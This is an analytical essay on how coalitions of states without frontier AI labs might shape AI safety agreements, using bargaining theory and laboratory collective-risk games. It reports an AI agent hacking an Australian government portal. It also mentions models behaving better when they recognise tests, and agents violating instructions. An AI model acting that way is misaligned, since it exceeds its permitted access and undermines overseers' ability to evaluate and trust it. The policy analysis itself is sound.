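# How coalitions of weak states could shape frontier AI safety agreements

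## Which states have no frontier lab, and what agreements they want to influence

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks, unlike programs that do a single job such as recognising faces. A frontier lab is a company or institute able to train such models. In 2026 the leading labs are in the United States and China. Nearly every other state has none, though a serious failure of a frontier model could harm people in any of them. This makes talks on AI safety awkward, because the states with most reason to want rules for the labs mostly cannot impose them.

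A weak state here is one with no frontier lab and little power to compel the states that have one, however well it is governed. Weak states can try to compensate by forming a coalition, a group that coordinates its positions in a negotiation. The members agree beforehand on what to ask for, make the same demand during the talks, and try to refuse separate offers. It is an open question whether such coalitions can change the rules that the United States, China and their AI companies accept.

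### Where the labs are

*Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier as largely a contest among three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. China has dozens of companies with competitive models, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and ByteDance. Even Meituan, a food-delivery company, released one in June 2026 that it trained entirely on Chinese chips. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that from 2023 to the end of 2025 every model at the frontier of its capability index came from the United States, while Chinese models trailed by seven months on average and never by more than fourteen.

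Other countries are far behind these two. South Korea's science ministry counts 59 notable American models in 2025, 35 Chinese and eight Korean, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), and the Korean models do not match the best American and Chinese ones. France has Mistral and Canada has Cohere, but neither company is competing for the lead. These countries lag mostly because they lack computing power and the money to buy it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly established in 2025, put the American share of computing power among the world's top 500 AI supercomputers at 75% and the Chinese share at 15%.

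A coalition of states without a frontier lab is unlikely to build one soon. Five American companies expect to spend more than $700 billion on capital projects in 2026, much of it for AI, and Brookings concludes that no group of middle powers could come near that sum. Pooled effort may still produce useful models, but without a frontier lab of their own, these states have to influence labs governed by other countries' laws.

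### Why a failure in one country can harm others

Accidents with AI agents are the clearest case. An agent is a system that plans and acts towards a goal, using tools such as a web browser, with little human oversight. Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that in June 2026 an OpenAI agent hacked the Australian government's Medicare Statistics Portal and accessed public and non-public files. Australia, which has no frontier lab, could investigate the breach and complain about it, but the company that ran the agent was based in the United States.

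AI can also cause harm without an accident, through cyberattacks. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes a competition in which an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. Criminal groups and state-linked attackers already use general-purpose AI. Some of these models are open-weight, so anyone can download them and run them privately, and the developer cannot recall them. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* described how one of them, the Chinese model GLM 5.3, turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at roughly $1,000 each. A decision in Beijing to release a model can therefore change which attacks a hospital in Peru has to defend against.

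Biological misuse would cross borders, since an epidemic does not stay in the country where someone made the pathogen. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to the models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. It is hard to assess how much the difficulty of getting materials still holds novices back.

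Loss of control means that AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Using evidence published before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems at the time weren't capable of this but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. Models had also become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release. By July 2026, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI was warning that there was no scientific guarantee that agents would follow instructions, and that cases of agents violating them were accumulating.

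Experts disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are. A summary of the safety report by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, noted that some consider loss of control implausible and others consider it sufficiently likely. Experts also disagree about how soon AI could surpass humans in every field. Segal wrote in *The AI Balance of Power* that many leaders of frontier labs think such AI could arrive within three to five years, while other researchers are more sceptical.

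Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess a frontier model themselves, and they depend on systems they cannot build, inspect or audit. Maria Ressa, the Philippine journalist who co-chairs the UN panel, told UN News (2026) that "not one country can actually deal with this technology on its own."

### Three groups of states without labs

These states differ a great deal in what they could withhold from the United States or China, and that affects what they want.

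Some of these states are middle powers, meaning they have economic or diplomatic weight but no leading frontier lab, with either a bottleneck input or a large market. A bottleneck input is a good or service that AI development needs and very few suppliers can provide. For example, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. India has an enormous population of potential customers, and data that American companies want. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) includes this kind of specialisation among four strategies open to middle powers.

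But the same assets give their owners a stake in the AI boom. A cap on AI development would presumably reduce ASML's orders and a testing rule would not, so the Dutch government would probably find the testing rule easier to support. In a foreword to the safety report, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, tied safety to inclusion and to fair access to computing power and data. States may also be tempted to use their leverage for themselves. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy, 2026) recommends a position in the supply chain chiefly as insurance against losing access to American models. A state that uses its leverage to secure its own access may have little left to push for a safety rule that benefits everybody.

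Other middle powers have neither a bottleneck nor a market large enough to matter much to the labs. Canada and South Africa roughly fit this group, though either might find an input that matters. They have capable diplomats, universities and AI strategies, but they mostly live with the effects of frontier AI and have little they could threaten to withhold. They should therefore want general rules more than the Netherlands does, because they have less bargaining power to protect themselves. Leicht's *The Awareness Gap* suggests another motive, which is that a country badly placed for an economy built on AI might do best by trying to slow the whole transformation. Such a country could join a safety coalition for reasons that have little to do with preventing catastrophe, and its partners would need to know that before relying on it.

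The remaining states are small, such as Barbados, or poor, such as Uganda, which has a far larger population. Neither country can offer an input or a market that the labs would miss. But each has a seat and an equal vote in the United Nations, and there are many states like them. Their governments tend to see AI through development. Bengio and colleagues estimate that probably fewer than one person in ten uses AI across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. The more immediate worries there are lost work in the informal economy and falling pay for tasks done for richer countries. Such a government may see a proposal to restrict frontier models as a way of locking it out, unless the proposal comes with money, training or access.

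Some of these states do not treat catastrophic risk as a priority, which is probably the largest obstacle to a coalition. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo that draws on research and a June 2026 workshop with the Carnegie Endowment, found that debates about AI in many middle powers and emerging economies focus on dependence, market concentration and subordination to a superpower more than on cyberattacks, biological threats and rogue agents. The memo reflects the views of researchers and invited experts, not a survey of governments, but events that month fit its account. The US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreigners from its most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. The company could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for all users until Washington lifted the order. Abroad, the main reaction was alarm about an American "kill switch",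 though the episode also drew attention to dangerous capabilities.

Stanford FSI expects that priorities could shift if powerful models spread and start to damage critical infrastructure across borders. Australia's experience is an early hint of this. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the Medicare breach in a speech at the UN (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*).

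A middle power can also align with a patron instead of joining a coalition. Chatham House's example is the United Arab Emirates, which gave up hopes of technological independence in return for privileged access to American AI, and negotiated good terms. Aligned states gain speed and stability, but they have few options if their patron's priorities change. They would be risky members of a coalition meant to press that patron.

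### The agreements under discussion

These states want to influence agreements that would establish catastrophic-risk norms, which are shared rules, binding or not, meant to prevent very large harm. The agreements vary widely in what the United States and China would agree to do.

Shared testing standards would set common tests for dangerous abilities and common thresholds for acting on the results. States with labs would have to make their companies run the tests before release and let others check the findings. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but Bengio and colleagues describe most such efforts as voluntary. A shared standard would also be only as reliable as its tests, and a model that recognises a test may behave better during it than afterwards.

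An incident-reporting agreement would require states with labs to make companies promptly disclose serious failures to foreign governments as well as their own. The Medicare breach happened in June but became public in late September, and Albanese complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the slow disclosure. A reporting rule could have given Australia more time to look for damage elsewhere, though it would not have stopped the agent. This request is more modest than the others, and a government could make it without believing in superintelligence.

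An international institution would be a permanent body with staff, a budget and a mandate. States with labs would have to fund it, share information with it, and admit any inspectors it had. The UN's scientific panel is a limited version. UN India's *AI explained* describes the panel's role as scientific rather than regulatory. It assesses evidence but cannot give orders.

A framework convention is a treaty that sets aims and institutions first and leaves detailed duties to later agreements. Governments did this for climate change, adopting a convention in 1992 and binding emission targets for rich countries in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. States with labs would at first have to do little more than join, report and keep negotiating, which would make it easier to get them to sign. However, a powerful state could then belong for years without accepting any burdensome duty.

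Limits on development might cap the computing power companies may use to train a model, or forbid training beyond some level of capability until safety methods improve. States with labs would have to restrain their own companies and let rival states verify compliance. The United States and China together have about 90% of the computing power in the leading AI supercomputers, so a limit they both accepted would cover most of the field, but it would be much less effective if either refused.

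### How states decide, and what counts as influence

Many international meetings work under a consensus rule, under which a decision passes unless a state present formally objects. Small states often value the rule because it gives Barbados the same formal power to stop a text as the United States has. But the United States and China can object too, so a text that every state accepts may require little of anyone.

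States can also use issue linkage, which means making a concession on one matter depend on a concession on another. Stanford FSI raises the possibility that the United States could offer assured access to frontier models in exchange for safety and security commitments. A coalition of weaker states could use the same tactic on the United States, for instance by tying the supply of chipmaking equipment to a rule on incident reporting. States with nothing the United States wants would find this hard to do alone, and Stanford FSI doubts that even states that have something to offer can do it often, since the companies they put pressure on will look for new suppliers.

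When a coalition claims success, the claim may concern any of four levels of influence:

1. The agenda: powerful states have to discuss a subject that they would have left alone. Albanese's speech was an attempt at this.
2. The wording: a declaration or treaty contains language that the coalition wanted, such as a numerical goal, a deadline, or "shall" in place of "should".
3. The institutions and money: a new body, fund or seat at the table exists because the coalition pressed for it. The UN panel has members from Uganda and from Saint Kitts and Nevis, and only two each from the United States and China, though all of them serve in a personal capacity.
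4. The conduct of the powerful: the United States, China or their companies do something that they would not otherwise have done, such as delaying a release, admitting inspectors or paying for damage.

Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next. A coalition can win treaty language without changing any lab's practice, and it can occasionally change practice without a treaty. Influence at the fourth level matters most for safety but is the hardest to prove, because powerful states often change policy for their own reasons. For example, foreign users regained access to Anthropic's models when the United States lifted its June order, but that would count as influence only if foreign pressure had contributed to the decision.

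## Bargaining theory: how a weaker side can gain from a stronger one

Weak states often get more from negotiations with strong ones than their armies and economies would suggest. *Power and Negotiation* (2000), a collection of case studies edited by the political scientist William Zartman and the psychologist Jeffrey Rubin, starts from the question of how weaker parties can negotiate with stronger ones "and still get something". Rubin's colleague Jeswald Salacuse recalled in *The Lion and the Lamb* (Tufts Magazine, 2010) that the two of them once recommended the study of negotiation to a group of university presidents. The head of a large Indian university objected that when a lamb negotiates with a lion, the lamb always gets eaten. Rubin and Salacuse later went through numerous cases and found that some small countries had done surprisingly well. Case studies can't establish how often this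 happens, but they give theorists something to explain.

The puzzle depends partly on what "power" means. Zartman points out in *Justice in Negotiation* that if power means the ability to move the other side, whoever wins was more powerful by definition, and there is nothing left to explain. If power means resources, the puzzle is real, because states with far more resources frequently do well but also frequently do badly. Zartman and Rubin's collection defines power as an act meant to move another party in a desired direction, so it makes sense to ask which acts are open to a state with few resources. Zartman also reports that talks between unequal parties tend to be more efficient and satisfying than talks between equals, although an efficient negotiation can still give the weaker side very little.

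### Power on the issue at hand

Habeeb, in *Power and Tactics in International Negotiation* (1988), approached the puzzle by separating a state's overall power from its power on the issue at hand. Overall power covers everything a state could draw on, such as its army, economy and population. Issue-specific power covers only what affects the negotiation in question, and Habeeb traced it to three things:

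- **Alternatives:** how many other options a side has if the talks fail, and how feasible they are.
- **Control:** how far a side can bring about the outcome it wants without the other's help.
- **Commitment:** how much a side wants a settlement. This can work in either direction. A determined state may put its best diplomats on the problem and hold out for longer, but a state that badly needs a deal may accept poor terms.

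Aid workers' talks with armed groups show how far apart the two kinds of power can be. A UN agency has rich governments behind it, and a local militia may have a few hundred fighters and a road. But the agency needs the road, and the militia needs little from the agency in the short term. Clements (2018), in *Overcoming Power Asymmetry in Humanitarian Negotiations with Armed Groups*, describes how the agency's position gets worse as a conflict continues, because growing need among civilians puts it under pressure to concede. In Bosnia in the 1990s, about 30% of food aid went to Serb areas, which matched the Serb share of the pre-war population, although need was far greater elsewhere. (Clements notes that another account has the aid mostly following need.)

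Weakness can be a source of power on a specific issue if it threatens someone stronger. *The power of the "weak" and international organizations* (Snidal, Hale and colleagues, 2024) cites research on countries that ask the International Monetary Fund for a bailout. These countries tend to get help faster and on better terms when the United States and other major shareholders have more money at stake in them.

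Something similar may explain why poor countries have gained more in environmental talks than in trade talks. Narlikar (2006), in *Fairness in International Trade Negotiations*, quotes Andrew Hurrell's remark that the environment is "an area where the poor matter to the rich". Rich countries could not protect the ozone layer if large developing countries kept producing the chemicals that destroy it, so they paid into a fund to help those countries stop.

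Whether poor countries matter to rich ones in AI safety depends on the agreement. The United States can make its own labs test their models without Uganda's help, so Uganda has almost no issue-specific power over a testing rule. But a criminal group that misuses an open-weight model could operate from almost anywhere, so its host government's help in tracing it would be useful. Unfortunately for the coalition, the labs' governments seem to need the least help with the agreements that would constrain labs most directly.

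### Borrowed power

A state with little power of its own can use someone else's. Zartman and Rubin called this "borrowing power," and Betzold's *Borrowing power to influence international negotiations* (2010) applies the idea to small island states in the climate talks from 1990 to 1997.

A small delegation that can't threaten a large one can still gain leverage from science by presenting evidence that the large one's own experts accept, as the small islands did with research on warming. It can also use law, because a demand is harder to dismiss if it rests on a principle that the stronger side has already endorsed. Snidal and colleagues give the example of the islands' appeal to the "polluter pays" principle.

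Allies can lend power too. Salacuse credits Egypt's president Anwar Sadat with building relations with the United States to influence Israel, which led to the 1979 peace treaty. A weaker side usually has to win public opinion through reframing, or changing what people understand a dispute to be about. Developing countries and health campaigners did this when they turned an argument over patents into one about access to medicines.

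Borrowed power has limits. An ally has its own interests and may want something in return. Scientific evidence helps most when experts agree, but they disagree about how likely AI is to escape human control. The forum also matters. Narlikar suggests, as a working hypothesis, that states do better when their demands fit an institution's existing norms. An appeal for redistribution would then be more likely to succeed in the UN General Assembly, where most member states are poor, than in a body built around reciprocal concessions.

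### How a better fallback changes the split

A party's fallback is what it gets if there is no agreement. Negotiation manuals call it the best alternative to a negotiated agreement, or BATNA. In *The Bargaining Problem*, the mathematician John Nash (1950) gave the standard account of how fallbacks affect a deal. He concluded that two parties who can both gain by cooperating will choose the deal that maximises the product of their gains, where each side's gain is what it gets from the deal minus its fallback.

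Suppose an agreement creates a benefit worth 10, which a weak state and a strong state can divide as they like. If the weak state gets *x*, the strong state gets 10 − *x*. If the weak state's fallback is worth *w* and the strong state's is worth *s*, Nash's solution is the value of *x* that maximizes (*x* − *w*)(10 − *x* − *s*). That value is (10 + *w* − *s*)/2.

| Weak state's fallback | Strong state's fallback | Weak state gets | Strong state gets |
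|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0 | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 6 | 3 | 7 |
| 0 | 4 | 3 | 7 |

If the two sides have equal fallbacks, they split the benefit equally, however large the strong state's army is. If the strong state could get 6 without an agreement, it ends up with 8 and the weak state gets 2. The weak state can then raise its share to 3 by either improving its own fallback by 2 or worsening the strong state's by 2, since each unit of change in either fallback shifts the weak state's share by half a unit.

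The choice of the product looks arbitrary, but Nash derived it from conditions that a reasonable bargain should meet. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, lists four:

1. The parties don't pass over a deal that would be better for one and no worse for the other.
2. If their positions are identical, they gain equally.
3. The units in which we measure each side's satisfaction make no difference.
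4. If some deals that they would not have chosen become impossible, they choose the same deal as before.

These conditions lead to the deal with the largest product of gains. We can choose units so that this deal gives each side a gain of 1. No available deal can then have gains that add up to more than 2. If one did, some lottery between it and the first deal would have a larger product, and Nash allowed the parties to agree on lotteries. We can then add hypothetical deals until the two sides' options are symmetrical, while keeping the sum of the gains at 2 or less. By the first two conditions, the parties would pick the deal that gives each of them 1. By the fourth, they would still pick it after we removed the added deals.

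Nash assumed that both sides are highly rational, equally skilled, and fully informed about what the other wants, which is rarely true of diplomats. Kıbrıs describes a version for unequal bargainers that weights each side's gain by its bargaining power. If the strong state has a weight of 0.8 and the weak state 0.2, and neither has a fallback, the weak state gets 2 out of 10 instead of the 5 it would get with equal weights. A fallback of 4 would raise its share to 5.2, so a weaker delegation has even more reason to improve its fallback. But nobody can observe the weights directly, and an analyst who infers them from the outcome runs into Zartman's problem of calling the winner powerful because it won.

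Fear of failure also affects the result. In an example from Kıbrıs, the European Union and a country seeking to join it negotiate over the country's tariff on European goods, set between 0 and 1. The country wants a high tariff and the Union a low one, but both prefer any tariff to a breakdown. If they are equally tolerant of risk, they settle on 1/2. If the country becomes more averse to risk, the tariff drops to 1/3. A government that is more afraid of the talks collapsing therefore gets a worse deal, at least when the other side knows about its fear.

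Nash also assumed that neither party can affect the other's well-being without its consent. This assumption matters more for frontier AI because it does not hold for a lab state. Without an agreement, the lab state's companies go on releasing models, and other countries live with the consequences. Suppose this would leave the weak state 4 worse off, so its fallback is −4, while the strong state's is 0. The weak state's share of the 10 then falls from 5 to 3. The states that would suffer most from a catastrophe have the worst fallbacks, so the theory predicts that they will get the worst terms.

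If the lab state would suffer too, so that both fallbacks are −4, the shares return to 5 each. A government bargains on the fallback it believes it has, so evidence that could convince Washington or Beijing of the danger to their own countries would be valuable to everyone else. This is probably the clearest reason for weak states to use science to gain bargaining power.

A state can also improve its own fallback. Snidal and colleagues describe how African governments got more money for their priorities, and more freedom over policy, from traditional lenders such as the World Bank once China and private investors offered alternative finance. A state that can run a good open-weight model is similarly less dependent on American companies. This gives it a fallback in talks about access, but doesn't protect it from a dangerous model, and the spread of open-weight models may add to the danger.

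### Linking issues

So far the two sides have been dividing a single benefit. A negotiator in that situation is likely to use a distributive strategy, claiming as much as possible and conceding little. The Like Minded Group, a coalition of developing countries in trade talks, is a well-known example. A negotiator using an integrative strategy looks for exchanges that leave both sides better off, which usually requires more than one issue. McKibben, a political scientist who studied bargaining in the European Union, found that strong and weak states alike make concessions when they value the issues differently, and rarely do so when fighting over one issue.

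In Nash's own example, Bill and Jack have possessions to barter but no money. Jack's pen is worth 10 to Bill and only 1 to Jack, and his toy and knife are also worth more to Bill. Bill has little that Jack wants much. In the deal with the largest product of their gains, Bill trades a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for the pen, the toy and the knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. If they could also use money, and a unit of it was worth the same to both, each object would go to whoever valued it most, the total gain would rise to 18, and Bill would pay Jack until each had gained 9. This side payment, meaning money or another benefit given to win a party's consent, nearly doubles Jack's gain. His position is much like that of a country with one valuable input and no use for what the buyer usually offers.

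Tollison and Willett (1979), in *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations*, applied the logic of exchange to states. They observed that most of the well-known proposals for linkage seemed to come from countries trying to extend their dominance in one area into others. They added that linkage may also benefit both sides by combining two agreements that would each leave one side worse off. A coalition that ties the supply of an input to a safety rule would use its strong position in one market to get its way on another matter, but the lab state could still come out ahead.

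In *Negotiation arithmetic* (1983), Sebenius treated the issues and parties in a negotiation as things that negotiators choose. Adding an issue can create room for a deal where there was none. It can also let one side use its power to take more, or destroy a deal that was within reach. Adding or removing parties has similar effects.

The talks over Namibia illustrate both moves. South Africa ruled the territory and said it would leave only if the successor government was peaceful and friendly, while the liberation movement SWAPO held that the country already belonged to it. Zartman describes years of deadlock. American mediators then tied South Africa's withdrawal from Namibia to the withdrawal of Cuban troops from neighbouring Angola, and Angola's government replaced SWAPO in the talks with South Africa. The parties reached an agreement on that basis in 1988, but it took a long time. Carraro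 and Marchiori (2004), in *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, note that even the pioneers of the theory warned that negotiating several issues together adds costs. A safety agreement tied to chipmaking machines would need trade ministries and export-control lawyers as well as AI experts, and a dispute over any part could delay the whole agreement.

### A worked example

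Suppose a ten-member coalition wants a lab state to adopt a testing rule that would leave the lab state worse off by 4 and each member better off by 1. The lab state would refuse if it got nothing in return. But one member, the supplier, controls an input the lab state needs. Access to the input would be worth 7 to the lab state, and providing it would leave the supplier worse off by 3, perhaps because of lost business elsewhere or the risk of retaliation.

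If the coalition trades the input for the rule, the lab state gains 7 and loses 4, so it nets 3. The coalition gains 10 and loses 3, so it nets 7. Both sides are better off than with no deal.

Within the coalition, the supplier bears the whole cost of 3 and gets only 1 from the rule, so it loses 2 while its nine partners gain 9 between them. The partners would have to compensate it. If the compensation is *c*, the supplier ends up with *c* − 2, so it needs at least 2 to break even.

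The lab state could still try to break the coalition by privately offering the supplier a payment *p* for the input with no testing rule attached. The lab state would net 7 − *p*, which is more than the 3 it gets from the linked deal if *p* is below 4. The supplier would net *p* − 3, which is more than *c* − 2 if *p* is above 1 + *c*. Some price suits them both if *c* is less than 3, so the coalition holds only if *c* is at least 3.

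| Outcome | Lab state | Supplier | Other nine members | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Linked deal, no compensation | 3 | −2 | 9 | 10 |
| Linked deal, compensation of 2 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 10 |
| Linked deal, compensation of 3 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 10 |
| Separate sale at a price of 3.5 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 4 |

With compensation of 2, the lab state and the supplier would each gain 0.5 by switching to a separate sale at 3.5. The other nine members, who are not parties to the sale, would lose 7, leaving the world as a whole worse off by 6.

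The threshold of 3 is the rule's cost to the lab state (4) minus the supplier's own benefit from it (1). Neither the value of the input nor the supplier's cost of providing it affects the threshold. A more valuable input makes both the linked deal and the separate sale more attractive to the lab state, by the same amount. The compensation has to rise with the rule's cost to the lab state. If that cost were 6, the partners would have to pay at least 5. If it were only 1, as it might be for a simple duty to report incidents, they would not have to pay anything, provided that the lab state paid the supplier a fair price as part of the linked deal. This gives a coalition a reason to begin with modest requests.

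In the original example, the nine partners can easily afford to pay, since a third of a unit from each is enough and each keeps two thirds. But a partner that pays nothing still gets the full benefit of the rule, because a tested model is safer for everyone. Each partner would therefore like the others to pay, and if enough of them refuse to pay, the supplier will sell.

The supplier also has to believe that it will be paid. Powell (2006), writing about why states go to war, stressed that states may be unable to commit to a bargain when there is no authority above them. A Dutch government that gave up orders this year in return for payments over the next ten years would depend on nine finance ministries continuing to pay through several elections. The lab state could also take the input and later drop the testing rule. Paying into a fund beforehand would help protect the supplier, and delivering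 the input in instalments would help hold the lab state to its promise.

The example assumes that nobody outside the coalition sells the input. If an outsider offered it for less than 4, the lab state would buy from the outsider, and no amount of compensation within the coalition would prevent this.

The possibility of a separate sale can also hurt the coalition, even if no sale takes place, because it improves the lab state's fallback. In a model where the coalition bargains as one party and the two sides can exchange money, Nash's solution would divide the total gain of 10 equally if no separate sale were possible. If the lab state could count on buying the input at 3.5, its fallback would be 3.5 and the coalition's would be the supplier's profit of 0.5. The lab state would then get 6.5 and the coalition 3.5.

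### What a veto is worth

Small states have another asset in bodies that work by consensus, such as the World Trade Organization (WTO), where they have the same formal right to block a decision as large states.

Steinberg (2002), in *In the Shadow of Law or Power?*, argued that this equality is largely an appearance. He studied decisions in the WTO and its predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). He found that when states bargain within the rules, consensus produces deals that benefit everyone by roughly similar amounts. When they bring in power from outside the rules, "invisibly weighting" the process, the deals are lopsided and may leave some members worse off. Trade rounds have tended to begin with bargaining within the rules and end with bargaining based on outside power, and the binding obligations come at the end.

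The threat to leave is one such source of outside power. In 1994 the United States and the European Community concluded a round of trade talks by making the new agreements a single package and moving from the old GATT to the new WTO. A developing country that rejected the package could no longer expect to keep its old trading rights with them. It still had the right to say no, but it would now lose much more by doing so. In Nash's terms, the large states had lowered everyone else's fallback. Snidal and colleagues also mention less dramatic methods, such as small meetings that exclude weaker members and threats to restrict market access for countries that bring complaints.

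The reply to Steinberg is that powerful states also lose something by leaving. Snidal and colleagues describe institutions as partly a bargain in which strong states accept some limits and in return get much of what they want without open pressure, which is more burdensome to use. A state that leaves has to persuade or coerce other governments one at a time, and this matters more when it needs many of them. The United States and the European Community could threaten to leave the GATT because everybody else wanted to sell to their markets. The United States and China have most of the leading computing power, so they could agree on a limit to AI development without other governments. They would need those governments more for an agreement on reporting incidents or tracking misuse.

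The coalition also faces the problem that a veto protects the status quo. Developing countries benefited from a veto in trade talks because rich countries wanted new rules and needed their consent. In AI safety, the states without labs want new rules, and the United States or China can block them. The coalition's veto would give it leverage only if the states with labs wanted a decision from the same body, such as common technical standards that would make their products easier to sell abroad. Having many members is unlikely to be enough by itself. A chapter in *Loss and Damage from Climate Change* concludes that forming a coalition does not guarantee influence over a negotiation, and is even less reliable when decisions require consensus.

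### What a coalition needs

In theory, then, states without labs can influence a lab state's conduct, but only under demanding conditions:

- The coalition has something worth more to the lab state than the rule would cost it, and the lab state can't get it more cheaply elsewhere. Public approval or cooperation against crime could count as well as goods, though it's hard to say what a lab state would give up for them.
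- Its members can bear a delay. The lab state can simply wait if it knows that they will accept almost anything to avoid a breakdown.
- Those who gain from the rule pay those who bear its cost, and they settle the shares before the lab state makes its first private offer. The payment must at least cover the rule's cost to the lab state, less the supplier's own benefit from the rule.
- Members can tell when one of them is negotiating separately, and whether the lab state is carrying out the tests it promised. Nash assumed full information, but a real coalition would need export records, inspectors or something similar.
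- Walking out would cost the lab state more than accepting the rule. This is easiest to arrange when the rule is cheap and the lab state needs many other governments to make the agreement work.

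## Laboratory experiments on unequal groups facing a shared catastrophe

Bargaining theory predicts what rational, well-informed parties would do. Economists and biologists have put real people in similar situations, giving them money and letting them decide how much to spend on preventing a loss to their whole group. Most of these researchers had climate talks in mind, but the games also apply to other disasters that a group can avoid only if enough members make sacrifices.

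### The collective-risk game

The biologist Manfred Milinski and his colleagues introduced the collective-risk game in 2008. Six players each get €40, and in each of ten rounds they each put €0, €2 or €4 of it into a common account. After each round they see what the others gave. If the account reaches €120 by the end, the players keep whatever they did not contribute. If it falls short, they lose the rest too, with a probability they know in advance.

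An equal split costs each player €20 and leaves €20. If nobody pays and the probability of loss is *p*, each player ends up with 40(1 − *p*) on average, so the group does better by paying if *p* is above 1/2. But *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) shows that everyone giving nothing is an equilibrium even when the risk is high, because no player can reach the target alone. A player who gives less than the others can also expect to end up with more than they do, whether or not the group reaches the target.

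Milinski's team ran the game with loss probabilities of 10%, 50% and 90%. According to *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, only about half the groups reached the target at 90%, even though players in a group that paid nothing could expect to keep only €4 each. One group in ten succeeded at 50%, and none did at 10%. The failures at 10% made sense, because players would keep €36 on average if nobody paid, but only €20 if they split the target equally and reached it. The failures at 90% are more worrying, because these players had equal resources and knew exactly how much they needed to raise.

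### What poor players could get from rich ones

Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011) studied inequality between players in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*. They recruited 240 students in Magdeburg and set the risk of catastrophe at 50%. A computer made the choices for the first three rounds. In the unequal groups, it took €12 from each of three players, leaving them with €28, while the other three kept their full €40. Players in some groups could also announce twice during the game how much they intended to give, but these announcements were not binding.

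| Groups reaching the target, out of ten | No announcements | With announcements |
|---|---|---|
| Equal players | 5 | 7 |
| Rich and poor players | 2 | 6 |

Inequality made groups less likely to succeed, and talking seems to have offset most of that effect. But each version had only ten groups, so even the rise from two successful groups to six could be due to chance (*p* = 0.085, one-sided test).

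The poor players had good reason to hold out for a better split. If everyone gave €2 in each remaining round, a rich player would finish with €26 and a poor one with €14. But a poor player could also expect €14 if nobody gave anything more, so equal contributions offered the poor no gain. A rich player could expect only €20 in that case, so the rich stood to gain €6 each from equal contributions and could afford to give more than half of what was still needed.

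In the unequal groups that succeeded, rich players gave an average of €3.17 in the first free round, compared with €2.06 in the groups that failed. By the end, rich and poor players in the successful groups had each paid about €20 on average, including the contributions set by the computer. In the failing groups, the rich had paid €12.83 and the poor €18.17, of which only about €6 was voluntary, so the poor did not make up for what the rich held back. It is hard to say whether early generosity caused the success, because players chose their own contributions and some groups may have been more cooperative to begin with.

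States without frontier labs are in a worse position than the poor players in these experiments, who could credibly refuse because they had less to lose. Barbados would gain little from letting AI safety talks collapse, and the other negotiators would know it.

In 2011, Milinski's team tried another way to get rich players to contribute, by adding an intermediate target. Rich players received €40 to spend and another €60 that they had a 90% chance of losing if their group failed to raise €120. Poor players received half as much of each. Without the intermediate target, every all-rich group succeeded, as did 60% of the mixed groups. No all-poor group did, but these groups would have had to spend all their available money to succeed. In other sessions, a group also had to raise €60 by the end of round five. If it failed, it faced a 20% chance in each later round of losing a tenth of its money.

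Almost all the mixed groups met this first target. Rich players gave more in mixed groups than in all-rich groups, and they gave most where the poor gave least. But contributions fell after round five, and the share of mixed groups reaching the final target rose only from 60% to about two thirds. An early deadline with its own penalty led rich players to contribute sooner but did little to help groups reach the final target.

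Poor players don't always withhold contributions. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* also reports a version with starting sums from €20 to €60, in which players with less money bore an unfair share of the effort. *When Fairness Is Not Enough* likewise reports that the poor contributed disproportionately. PreventionWeb's *Climate change increases migration at the expense of the poor* describes a later game from Milinski's group in which the poor tried to raise the missing money once the rich had given a certain minimum, but most groups still failed.

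*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that communication helped cooperative players keep contributing when their group had fallen behind, but free riders ignored it. A coalition might therefore get more from encouraging governments that already lean towards its position than from lobbying the most reluctant one, although an AI agreement may need that government to take part.

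Side payments look more promising. The Frankfurt School, a German business school, reports an experiment with almost 1,000 participants in which rich and poor players could transfer money. Groups with this option were over 20 percentage points more likely to reach their goal. The poor players, who could cut emissions more cheaply, made more of the cuts, and both sides ended up better off. However, the money flowed from rich to poor, while a coalition of poor states that wanted to pay a lab state for restraint would have to send money the other way.

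### Bargaining with a right to refuse

In the games above, players contribute but never have to agree on a deal. The ultimatum game is the simplest experiment with a veto. One player proposes how to divide a sum, and if the other rejects the offer, both get nothing. A purely selfish responder would accept any offer above zero, so a selfish proposer should offer almost nothing. Gosnell and Tavoni (2017) note in *A bargaining experiment on heterogeneity and side deals in climate negotiations* that proposers consistently offer more than that, partly out of fairness and partly because they fear rejection. A veto can thus be worth more than selfish calculation suggests, but only when the stronger side also loses something if the deal is refused.

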